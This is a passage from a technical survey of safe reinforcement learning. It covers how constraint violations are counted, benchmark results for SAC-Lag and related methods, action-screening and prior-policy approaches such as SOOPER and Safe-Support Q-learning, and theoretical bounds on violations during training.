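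Counting events, as in the driving tasks, avoids cancellation but needs a suitable denominator. Li and colleagues count accidents over a fixed number of steps. A hesitant car that runs out of time uses 240 steps on one drive, while a decisive car might complete two drives in that time and face twice as many left turns. An agent can therefore lower its count by driving slowly, without making any turn safer. Accidents per completed drive would be a fairer comparison.

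An average over episodes also hides how unevenly violations are spread. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent with an ordinary limit in CarGoal1. Its average test cost was 24.4, but it exceeded the limit of 25 in 36% of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of 46. The difference was much larger for an agent that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) evaluated in PointPush1 in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Its average cost was 20, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Both results come from finished policies, but averaging over training episodes would hide the same kind of unevenness.

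Finally, an average over training runs may not describe any single run, and a developer who trains a real robot gets only one. On the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Liu, Zhang and Cong report an average cost of 195 for SAC-Lag, with a standard deviation of 389. Five runs would produce almost exactly these figures if four had no violations and one had 976 per episode, which is about what plain SAC incurs on this robot. If so, SAC-Lag worked in four runs and failed to restrain the robot at all in the fifth.

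### Results from OmniSafe and other groups

OmniSafe's benchmark page *Off-Policy Algorithms* has the broadest set of off-policy results, covering ten tasks at a limit of 25. It compares SAC, DDPG and TD3, each in a plain version, a Lagrangian version and a version with a PID multiplier.

Without a constraint, SAC had an average cost of 943 on the Ant and 982 on the HalfCheetah, meaning the robots exceeded the speed threshold almost constantly. Adding a Lagrangian multiplier (SAC-Lag) cut the cost to 5.7 on the Ant and zero on the HalfCheetah, but the reward on the Ant also fell from about 5,460 to 1,900. Across all ten tasks, the three Lagrangian agents ended above the limit in 8 of 30 cases and the three PID agents in 11 of 30. The highest cost among these cases was 92, for SAC with a PID multiplier on the Hopper.

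These costs were measured in evaluation after training, so they cannot separate the effects of exploration and cost estimates during data collection. They do help narrow down why costs exceeded the target. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag adjusts λ using measured episode costs, yet its cost still averaged 30.7 on Walker2d. Low cost estimates in the λ update therefore cannot explain the excess, but a multiplier that adjusts too slowly or a critic that ranks actions wrongly could.

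OmniSafe also trained its agents for three million steps instead of one million in the four most random tasks, because off-policy methods needed more experience there to estimate Q accurately. That agrees with the finding that cost estimates are the bottleneck in navigation. The agents also had three times as long to violate constraints, and none of those violations appear in the final figures.

Three papers from 2026 ran SAC-Lag again on many of the same tasks. The table gives its average test cost in each, at the same limit of 25:

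| Task | OmniSafe | Liu, Zhang and Cong | Moghimi and Ávila Pires | Tetteh and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.7 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0 | 195.3 | 146.0 | 308 |
| Hopper | 20.2 | 17.1 | 63.5 | 70 |
| Walker2d | 30.7 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 48 |

The PointGoal1 results agree reasonably well after allowing for training time, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps and the others for three million. On the running robots, training time was the same, but the costs differ so much that the algorithm stays within the cost limit in one paper and far exceeds it in another. HalfCheetah's cost ranges from 0 to 308, even though two of the three later papers used OmniSafe's own implementation. With three to five seeds per task, one failed run is enough to change the conclusion. Differences of this size between two methods in a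 single paper are therefore weak evidence unless the paper used many seeds, as the COX-Q experiments outside driving did.

None of these papers reran COX-Q. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also warn against comparing their results directly with those of COX-Q, ORAC and CAL, because those experiments used modified simulation settings.

The newer results also cast doubt on whether on-policy training by itself keeps agents within the cost limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong trained two on-policy methods, CPO and CUP, for as many steps as their off-policy agents. CPO ended above the limit in six of eight tasks, the off-policy SAC-Lag in four, and CUP in two. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks, so more training might have brought them within the limit, but only after further violations. In *CRAX* (2026), a fast simulator for comparing safe learning methods, SAC-Lag and its on-policy counterpart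 PPO-Lagrangian reached similar final rewards and costs on four tasks.

Only Tetteh and Fleming tested optimistic exploration again. They adapted ORAC, keeping λ fixed and shifting each action by at most 3% of its permitted maximum, and then removed the shift. On the HalfCheetah and the Hopper, the average over the agent's worst tenth of test episodes still stayed within the limit for every seed without the shift. On the Hopper, the agent also earned more reward. This suggests that the target policy can learn which actions are dangerous without optimistic exploration.

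This result fits the locomotion experiments of Li and colleagues, in which optimism raised the training cost and the high rewards came more from the quantile critics than from the exploration. But the shift was small, and Tetteh and Fleming measured only test episodes. Their ablation therefore suggests that a robot with an informative cost signal can do without optimistic exploration, but it doesn't show how many violations the shift added during training.

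## Screening actions and collecting data with a policy already known to be safe

The remedies described so far improve the target policy or limit how far exploration departs from it. Early in training, the target policy often exceeds the constraint limit, and these remedies still let the agent execute its actions. Other methods check or change each action just before the agent takes it, or use a policy already known to be safe to collect some or all of the data. The behaviour policy can then be safer than the target policy, which makes the behaviour gap negative.

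### Resampling risky actions

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats a violation as a catastrophic failure, such as a fall, that ends the episode. An episode then contains at most one violation, so its expected cost equals its probability of failure. The limit χ is the highest allowed probability of failure.

The cost critic takes in a state and an action and predicts the probability that a failure follows. Its training loss includes the same kind of cautious term that Zhang, Lin and colleagues use, which raises predictions for the current policy's actions relative to those in the buffer. Before each step, the agent uses this critic to screen its action:

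1. It samples an action from its current policy.
2. If the predicted risk Q_c is at most a threshold ε, it executes the action.
3. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times.
4. If no sample passes, it executes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The threshold depends on the failure rate in the previous round of data collection:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate).

With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. The factor 1 − γ spreads the remaining allowance over the steps of an episode, which COX-Q's step rule does not do. The screening rule is also stricter than a bound on the cost advantage, because it limits all the predicted risk, not only the part the action adds.

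If the failure rate reaches χ, the threshold drops to zero or below, so practically no action passes and the agent takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk. The first round starts the same way because the algorithm uses χ as the initial failure rate. In the paper's implementation, the agent takes the lowest-risk sample even when several pass, so the threshold may have little influence on the choice.

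Picking the lowest of 100 estimates also brings back the bias from minimisation. If the actions are equally risky and the critic's errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the lowest estimate is on average 0.049 too low. An action can therefore pass the screen even when its true risk is well above the threshold.

The paper tests the method on five simulated tasks: two robots navigating around traps, an arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm pushing a block within a boundary, and a four-legged robot walking without falling. With χ = 0.03 and four seeds, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and a variant with an ensemble of critics also reached almost zero failures, but later in training. Lowering χ reduced failures further but made reward grow more slowly.

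### Editing the proposed action

Resampling can find only actions that the policy is likely to take. If a car's policy outputs an acceleration of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 samples will practically never include braking at −0.5. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) presents SEditor, which trains a second policy that can change the first policy's action from 0.8 to −0.5.

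The first policy takes in the state and proposes an action â that should bring a high reward. The second, the safety editor, takes in the state and the proposal, and outputs a correction Δa. The robot then executes

a = clip(â + 2Δa),

where clip keeps each component within the permitted range. In the example, a correction of −0.65 turns 0.8 into −0.5. The factor of 2 allows the editor to override any proposal, even to turn full acceleration into full braking.

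Both policies learn off-policy from a replay buffer. The first maximises the predicted reward of the edited action, so it learns to make proposals that remain useful after editing. In the notation used here, the editor minimises

max(0, Q_r(s, â) − Q_r(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a).

The first term is the reward that the edit gives up. Suppose the proposal has Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 3, and an edit would change these to 9 and 1. At λ = 1, leaving the proposal alone scores 3 and editing it scores 2, so the editor learns to make the edit. At λ = 0.4, the scores are 1.2 and 1.4, so it learns to leave the proposal alone. The agent adjusts λ using the costs in fresh data, because the authors consider critic estimates too inaccurate for this. It uses a much higher learning rate for λ than for the other parameters.

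The SEditor experiments set a target of one violation per 2,000 steps, which is 50 times stricter than a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps. They cover twelve navigation and two car-racing tasks, with nine seeds each. The main score is the agent's performance relative to unconstrained SAC, multiplied by the ratio of the target violation rate to the actual rate, with that second ratio capped at 1. An agent that performs 90% as well as SAC with twice the permitted violations scores 0.45. SEditor averaged 1.10, SAC-Lag with a double-sized policy network 0.67, and two on-policy methods 0.11 and 0.04. SAC itself scored 0.03 because of its violations. SEditor could exceed 1 because it outperformed SAC on some tasks. This was partly because SAC had no penalty for leaving the track, and its car often got lost.

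These scores cover only the last tenth of training, so they leave out the violations that occurred earlier. SEditor's violation rate occasionally oscillated around the target. In navigation, an editor that replaced the proposed action earned less reward than one that added a correction to it. Most proposed actions there are already safe, and an additive editor only has to learn to output a value near zero for them.

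### What an untrained critic cannot screen out

Both methods rely on a critic that learns from violations, so neither can protect the agent before the first ones occur. The cautious term in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss has almost no effect at this stage, because the current policy has collected most of the data and the actions it favours are much the same as those in the buffer.

If a robot is heading for a trap and the untrained critic predicts a risk between 0.010 and 0.012 for all 100 sampled actions, the agent's choice of the one with the lowest predicted risk is effectively random. An untrained editor is no better, because its arbitrary corrections can turn a safe proposed action into a dangerous one.

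Even at χ = 0, Bharadhwaj and colleagues observed quite a few failures early in training, which they attribute to the critic's errors. At the other thresholds, too, the failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below χ. They prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update, but acknowledge that it does not precisely account for these early errors. They write that an agent that learns only from its own experience cannot avoid failures entirely. Yu, Xu and Zhang also accept violations during exploration, and recommend their setting for training in simulation or where something else protects the robot from damage.

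One solution is to train the critic on earlier unsafe experience. Recovery RL, which Yu, Xu and Zhang discuss as related work, learns its cost critic from an existing dataset and then keeps it fixed. When the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. In SQRL, the agent deliberately visits both safe and unsafe states during pre-training. Violations still occur, but they can happen in a simulator or already be recorded in old data.

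Engineers who know the robot's dynamics can do without a learned critic. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety layer called ATACOM, which needs a model of how the state responds to control inputs and a formula for each constraint. From these it computes whether an action would move the robot towards a constraint boundary. The paper's version weakens only the actions that would.

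When combined with SAC, the layer kept violations close to zero throughout training on simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks, over 15 seeds. Small violations remained when a fast arm moved in ways the model did not capture, because the model left out motor torques and the low-level controller. In a variant that learned the constraints from data, most of the improvement in safety came from shortening the unconstrained warm-up.

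### Learning only from a safe policy's data

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) collects all its data with a fixed behaviour policy π_b and assumes that this policy's trajectories never leave a set of safe states. It therefore does not need a critic that recognises danger. The behaviour policy does not have to earn much reward, but it has to be random enough to explore the safe set. The target policy does not act during training, so its mistakes cannot cause violations then.

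Developers can obtain π_b by training a neural network to imitate hand-written rules or an existing controller, then adding randomness. They can also fit π_b to a dataset that contains only safe steps. A policy fitted this way may still give some probability to unsafe actions, so the agent learns from the dataset alone and the fitted policy never controls the robot.

Learning from safe data alone creates a difficulty of its own. The agent never sees what happens after an unsafe action, so its estimate for that action may be far too high. The method therefore penalises policies that differ from π_b. With r for the reward and s′ for the next state, the reward critic's training target is

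y = r + γ max over π of {average of Q_r(s′, a) under π − τ KL(π ‖ π̃_b)},

where τ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy π̃_b is a smoothed copy of π_b that gives every action at least a small probability, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite for actions that π_b never takes. Solving the maximisation gives

y = r + γτ ln Σ π̃_b(a|s′) exp(Q_r(s′, a)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions. If s′ ends the episode, y is just r.

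Suppose π_b always takes the first of two actions, and smoothing gives the second a probability of 0.01. The critic correctly predicts 1 for the first action but wrongly predicts 3 for the second, which is unsafe. Ordinary Q-learning would use the higher value, 3. At τ = 1, the formula gives ln(0.99e¹ + 0.01e³) = 1.06, so the error barely affects the target. At τ = 0.2, the result is 2.08, so the error has a much larger effect.

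Once the critic has finished training, the agent derives the target policy from it:

π(a|s) ∝ π̃_b(a|s) exp(Q_r(s, a)/τ).

In the example, with the same predictions, this policy takes the unsafe action 7% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.6% at τ = 0.2. The KL term therefore makes unfamiliar actions less likely but does not rule them out. Safety during training comes entirely from π_b. A policy derived this way can still be dangerous when it first controls the robot.

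For continuous actions, the agent replaces the sum in the target with an average over actions sampled from π̃_b. It then fits a Gaussian policy with mean μ to the formula above. When π_b is a controller with mean μ_b and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the fitting loss is

‖μ(s) + w − μ_b(s)‖²/(2σ²) − Q_r(s, μ(s) + w)/τ,

where w is random noise. The first term pulls the policy towards the controller and the second towards a higher predicted reward. The states in this step come from a Gaussian distribution instead of the buffer. That may suit a small task whose states stay near zero, but for a robot with many joints, most such states would be unlike any that it visits.

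The experiments use two small tasks with five seeds each. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes, and its hand-written behaviour policy never steps into one. The new method and ordinary Q-learning both did better than this policy, and the new method learned faster and more consistently. All rewards in this task are zero or positive, and untried actions kept a value of zero, so unsafe actions never looked attractive. The task therefore hardly tests the main danger of learning from safe data.

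In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues count a tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policy imitated a conventional controller. With only two actions, left and right, the method consistently reached the best possible result, while most of the standard algorithms it was compared with failed or were unstable. Among agents that balanced the pole for close to 500 steps, its policies had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost all settings. But the method earned little reward with continuous actions and a behaviour policy fitted to safe data. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect estimate of that policy.

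### Handing over to a conservative prior

A fixed behaviour policy does not improve as the agent learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method in which the learning policy collects data itself until continuing could break the cost limit. A conservative policy, called the prior, then takes over.

The prior policy must meet the cost limit under every model of the dynamics that is plausible before training. The theory also assumes that, from any state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the limit. Developers can train the prior policy in a simulator with varied physics or on recorded data, adding a penalty where predictions are uncertain.

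During training, the agent fits an ensemble of neural networks to all its stored steps, to predict how the robot moves. It uses this model to estimate Q_c for the prior and adds a penalty wherever the networks disagree. Before step t, it computes

Φ = cost so far + γ^t Q_c(s, a),

where the cost so far is also discounted and Q_c is the cautious estimate for taking the proposed action a and then following the prior. If Φ is below d, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode.

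Suppose d = 2.5, and after 50 steps the Ant has accumulated a discounted cost of 1.2. At γ = 0.99, future costs have a weight of 0.605. A proposed action with a Q_c of 1.8 gives Φ = 2.29, so the Ant executes it. An action with a Q_c of 2.4 gives Φ = 2.65, which exceeds d, so the prior takes over.

The rule works because an action passes the test only if the prior policy could take over at the next step and finish the episode within the expected budget. If the next action then fails its test, the agent does not execute it and the prior policy takes over. If the first action of the episode fails, the prior policy runs the whole episode, which by assumption meets the limit. Unlike COX-Q's step rule, this test counts costs already incurred, so the agent cannot use the same allowance again at every step.

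Under these conditions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every training episode, where δ is the chance that the model's uncertainty bounds are wrong. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise and sufficiently smooth dynamics, with known bounds on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The neural networks in the experiments only approximate these conditions.

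The agent trains its own policy in episodes simulated by the learned model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states to encourage exploration. An episode ends wherever the prior would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from there. This gives the policy an incentive to find ways of continuing that earn more than the estimate without triggering a handover. Without these early endings, the agent failed to reach the best safe performance in two tasks.

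In five simulated tasks, each agent started from a prior policy trained under different physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five, and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within it. Costs were averaged over batches of 128 episodes, and the experiments were repeated with five seeds. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in a task with camera images as input, and when the prior policy was trained on two million recorded steps of PointGoal1.

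The same was true on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a new action every 60th of a second. Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit during training, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior. In another experiment, 25,000 recorded steps from the real car were enough to train a usable prior.

In a version of PointGoal1 with a smaller target, Wendl and colleagues also replaced the prior with a simple rule that brakes the robot. With this rule, the agent stayed within its limit but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with the prior as a backup. Part of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from starting with a policy that can already do much of the task.

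### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | Needed before training | Protection during data collection | Main loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative safety critic | Only a failure signal | Lower risk once the critic has learned from failures | Safe actions whose risk the critic overestimates |
| SEditor | Only a cost signal | Low violation rate late in training | Corrections that trade reward for lower cost |
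| ATACOM | Model of the dynamics and constraint formulas | Every step, apart from model errors | Fast or direct motions that cross a boundary |
| Safe-support Q-learning | Safe random controller or safe data | Every state, if the controller is safe | Actions that the controller rarely takes |
| SOOPER | Conservative prior and bounds on model error | Expected cost of every episode | Episodes that the prior has to finish |

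An agent can use safe data to learn which actions to stay close to, and records of accidents to learn which ones to avoid. A cost critic trained only on safe steps would predict zero cost everywhere, so it could not screen actions.

Safe-support Q-learning probably has the most restrictive trade-off. If the controller gallops with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise trots, the predicted reward for galloping must be 6.9τ higher for the target policy to choose the two equally often. A lower τ makes it easier for the target policy to favor rarely used actions, but also gives more weight to errors in the predicted rewards of unfamiliar actions. If the controller never reaches a valuable part of the safe set, the agent has no data from there at any τ.

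SOOPER loses reward mainly at the start, when uncertainty in the model causes early handovers to the safe policy. As the model improves, the agent can keep control for longer, and the theory bounds the total loss. ATACOM restricts actions permanently. In the quadrotor task and one of the air hockey tasks, unconstrained SAC performed better by violating the constraints, so ATACOM's lower performance there is a loss only if those violations were acceptable.

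### No unsafe states or a low average cost

The methods also differ in what they count as safe. Lim and colleagues want the agent to avoid every unsafe state during training, but concede that a small probability of reaching one remains in practice. ATACOM constrains every step. The other three methods limit an average, which permits some violations. At χ = 0.03, for example, an agent trained for 10,000 episodes can fail 300 times without exceeding its limit.

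SOOPER's guarantee also allows individual episodes to exceed the cost limit. Suppose the Ant's prior has an expected cost of 2.2, and a push at the first step adds 0.2. The total of 2.4 is below the limit of 2.5, so the agent may push. If the push causes a violation, the prior takes over, and the expected total for that episode is 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.2. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over all episodes, including those in which the push does no harm.

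An average limit is usually reasonable for a speeding Ant, where banning every violation would sacrifice reward for little benefit, but even a low average may be unacceptable for a car that could hit a pedestrian. Setting d to zero would not make SOOPER practical for the car, because Φ is never negative. No action would pass the test, and the prior would control every episode from start to finish.

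## What can be proved about violations during learning

SOOPER's guarantee covers the expected cost of every training episode. Most theorems about learning under a cost limit are weaker, because they bound only the total violation over many episodes. The protection such a bound gives depends on whether episodes below the limit can offset those above it in the total.

### Two ways to add up violations

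Let C_k be the expected cost of the policy that acts in episode k, and d the limit per episode. Over K episodes, the total violation can mean either of two sums:

signed violation = Σ (C_k − d)

positive-part violation = Σ max(0, C_k − d).

Suppose the Ant alternates between policies with expected costs of 15 and 35, and the limit is 25. The signed excesses are −10 and +10, so they cancel every two episodes. The positive-part violation grows by 10 every two episodes and reaches 5,000 after 1,000 episodes. An agent can therefore have a total signed violation of zero while exceeding its limit in half of its episodes.

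A bound on the positive-part violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the sum is at most 5,000, at most 500 episodes can exceed the limit by 10 or more. Theorists usually try to show that the sum grows more slowly than K, so that the average excess per episode tends to zero. They measure reward similarly, using the regret, which adds up how far each policy's reward falls below that of the best policy within the limit.

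### Why optimism leads to violations

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses OptCMDP, an agent that is optimistic about both reward and cost. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and puts confidence intervals around its estimates of the costs and transition probabilities. Each interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the corresponding count. Before each episode, the agent picks the most rewarding policy that would meet the limit if every uncertain quantity had its most favourable plausible value.

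This rule keeps the best safe policy available even when data are scarce, but it also allows an unsafe policy until the data show that it is unsafe. Suppose the agent correctly estimates that a gallop has a cost of 40 per episode, with an uncertainty of ±60/√n after n tries. The lower end of the interval stays below the limit of 25 for about 16 tries, so the gallop is allowed for that long and accumulates an excess of 240 violations. A fast trot with a cost of 31 is allowed for about 100 tries and accumulates an excess of 600.

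More generally, the excess of a policy that passes the test is at most about as large as the remaining uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 60/√k in episode k, the total excess over K episodes is at most about 120√K. For 10,000 episodes, this bound is 12,000 extra violations, an average of 1.2 per episode. For a million episodes, the bound on the average falls to 0.12.

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the positive-part violation and the positive-part regret over K episodes both grow no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and costs between 0 and 1 per step. They also assume that some policy meets the limit, but the agent does not have to know one.

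*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restates the main term of the bound as H²√(S³AK), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, that is 20 million times √K. An episode of 100 steps can contain at most 100 violations, so the bound is no lower than the largest possible total until the agent has trained for about 40 billion episodes. The bound shows how violations grow in the long run, but it is too loose to guarantee anything about a training run of realistic length.

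### Multipliers without cancellation

OptCMDP solves a large linear program before every episode. Efroni and colleagues also analysed less computationally demanding agents that use a Lagrange multiplier, but could bound only their signed violation. They believe the weaker bound reflects how the algorithms behave, not just a gap in the proof. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weaker bound to oscillation, which keeps the individual policies from settling near the limit even when their average does.

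Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first such bound on positive-part violation for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and λ in turn. They add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and pull the multiplier towards zero:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C − d),

where C is the estimated cost, τ sets the strength of the pull, and the agent keeps λ between zero and a maximum.

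The spring model of the multiplier shows what the pull does. With the same update, the equation for the excess e becomes

e″ + ητe′ + aηe = aητλ*.

The middle term damps the swings until they die out, but the excess now settles at τλ* instead of zero. With λ* = 2.5 and τ = 0.1, the discounted cost stays 0.25 above the limit, or 2.5 violations per episode. A smaller τ reduces this permanent excess but also weakens the damping.

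Müller and colleagues therefore make τ smaller for longer training runs and obtain a bound that grows as K^0.93. At this rate, halving the average excess takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times for √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later proved a regret bound of order √K.

In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the modified algorithm's oscillations died down. Raising the learning rate made the ordinary algorithm's oscillations faster but not smaller. This differs from what Stooke and colleagues found, probably because Müller and colleagues use one learning rate for both the policy and λ. In the spring model, the oscillations shrink only if λ's learning rate rises relative to the policy's. The simulations used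 hand-tuned settings because the theorem's settings show a benefit only after many episodes.

### Starting from a policy with room to spare

Because an agent without prior knowledge cannot avoid violations altogether, Liu, Zhou and colleagues assume that it starts with one strictly safe policy and knows its expected cost, which is below the limit by some margin m. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost:

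1. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to every estimated cost.
2. It runs the safe policy until that policy's own raised cost is less than halfway between its true cost and the limit.
3. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit.

As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, the raised cost is never below the true cost, so every policy the agent runs is safe. With high probability, the violation is therefore zero in every episode, and the regret still grows as √K.

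The margin between the safe policy's cost and the limit affects the regret partly by determining how long the agent has to run that policy. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes required. If the safe policy costs 15 and the limit is 25, the uncertainty must fall below 5, which takes about 144 episodes at ±60/√n. If the safe policy costs 20, the uncertainty must fall below 2.5, which takes about 576 episodes.

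Second, the margin m determines how much reward the agent gives up afterwards. The best policy usually has a cost of exactly 25, so adding any allowance w for uncertainty puts it over the limit. The agent could instead choose at random before each episode, following the best policy with probability p and the safe one otherwise. If w is the same for both policies, the mixture's cost including the allowance is 25 − m(1 − p) + w, which is within the limit if p is at most 1 − w/m. For w = 2, the agent can follow the best policy 80% of the time with a margin of 10, but only 50% with a margin of 4. With no margin, it could never leave the safe policy. The loss in reward is proportional to w/m, which is why the regret bound contains a factor of 1/m.

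Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP is so cautious in practice that it falls back on the safe policy for long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about the transition probabilities, which gives it more reason to explore. The allowance added to the costs is large enough to cover the resulting error, so the guarantee of zero violation still holds. Its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

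The experiments compared the algorithms over 20 runs on small problems, including one in which a base station streams media to a device and may use its fast service only half the time on average. OptCMDP violated the constraints significantly, while DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations, and DOPE approached the best reward much sooner. However, the theory requires DOPE to run the safe policy for a number of episodes of order S²AH⁴/m². For the streaming task, with S = 21 buffer levels, A = 2 actions, H = 10 steps and a margin of m = 4, this is about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithms.

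### Zero violation with unsafe episodes

Some results described as zero or bounded violation refer to the signed sum, in which later safe episodes can make up for earlier unsafe ones. One example is the bound for OptPess-PrimalDual, a second algorithm from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, which applies when the achievable safety margin is known but a policy that achieves it is not. The algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates but tightens the limit in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Over K episodes, the tightening adds up to about √K, which offsets the violations that optimism causes. The signed sum, cut off at zero, therefore stays below a constant however long training lasts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates constraints in its initial episodes.

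Triple-Q, by Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, is closer in design to SAC-Lag because it does not estimate transition probabilities. It keeps one table of Q-values for reward and another for the constraint. A third quantity, the virtual queue, adds up past violations and serves as the multiplier. In the notation used here, the agent takes the action with the highest

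Q_r(s, a) − (Z/η) Q_c(s, a),

where Z is the length of the queue and η is now a scaling constant. It updates Z only once every K^0.6 episodes, so that the Q-values have time to adapt to each new penalty. It also tightens the limit slightly, so the queue overestimates the violation.

Wei and colleagues prove that the regret grows as K^0.8, where K is the number of episodes, and that the signed violation is zero or less once K is large enough. Some strictly safe policy must exist, but the agent does not have to know it. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, K must exceed 10^24, even without the logarithmic factor in the condition. Triple-Q can also use neural networks instead of tables, but the theorem does not cover that version.

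### Checking a policy against many possible worlds

A robot with continuous states almost never returns to exactly the same one, so counting visits does not work. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead models the robot's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws many possible versions of the dynamics from this model. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them.

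With enough samples, at least one is very likely to lie within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics. The tightened constraint allows for the remaining difference in cost, so a policy that satisfies it in every sample also satisfies the original constraint under the true dynamics. As the agent collects data, it clips the samples to the range that is still plausible, which lets it accept policies with higher reward.

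SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each policy must visit states and actions whose total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and training ends when no safe policy can do so. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training ends after finitely many episodes and the expected cost is within the limit in every one. The final policy is then nearly as good as any that the agent could have reached from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones.

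The proof requires a set of initial policies that are safe under all plausible dynamics, and a known bound on how far the true dynamics differ from the initial guess. It can also require an impractical number of samples, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a robot with 25 state variables, 1,000 steps per episode, a margin of 10 and process noise of 0.01, ζ must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the bound on the initial error is 1, at least 800,000 samples are needed at 95% confidence, and such a small ζ makes the number far higher. Vignola and colleagues describe their sample bound as conservative and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

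In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with five seeds, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training. A variant that checked only the average prediction violated it in both tasks. A version for a real remote-controlled car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and began with recorded data. Over three seeds, the car stayed within its limit and improved on its initial policy, while using only the critics' mean estimate led to higher costs. The theorem does not apply to the neural version, but these experiments suggest that it is useful to require every member of an ensemble to predict safety.

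### A limit in every state

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a stricter kind of safety, in which the agent must never enter a state whose safety value is below a threshold. These values are unknown, so their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates them by averaging noisy measurements from nearby states. It requires a known limit L on how fast the safety value can change with distance.

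Suppose the threshold is 0.5, L is 0.08 per grid cell, and the agent is confident that a state has a value of at least 0.7. A state two cells away must then have a value of at least 0.54, so the agent can certify it without visiting it. Before entering, the agent checks that it can reach the state and return through other certified states. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state, and it finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

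Earlier methods of this kind used Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP takes constant time per measurement because it updates running totals for the nearby cells, but it needs more measurements to expand its safe area.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. It had no violations, while an earlier method, SNO-MDP, had one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

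The guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost, but it requires more prior knowledge. The agent must know exactly where each action leads and have a set of safe states to start from. A rover with a map may come close to meeting these conditions, but a simulated Ant learning to run does not, because it doesn't know where its actions lead.

### Assumptions that fail for deep off-policy agents

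The bounds for OptCMDP, DOPE and Triple-Q depend on a finite number of states. If a robot's state consists of 25 numbers and developers divide each into only ten ranges, there are 10^25 states. The agent would never visit most of them, so their confidence intervals would never shrink. A neural critic avoids this problem by generalising from similar states, but the proofs do not cover the errors this introduces.

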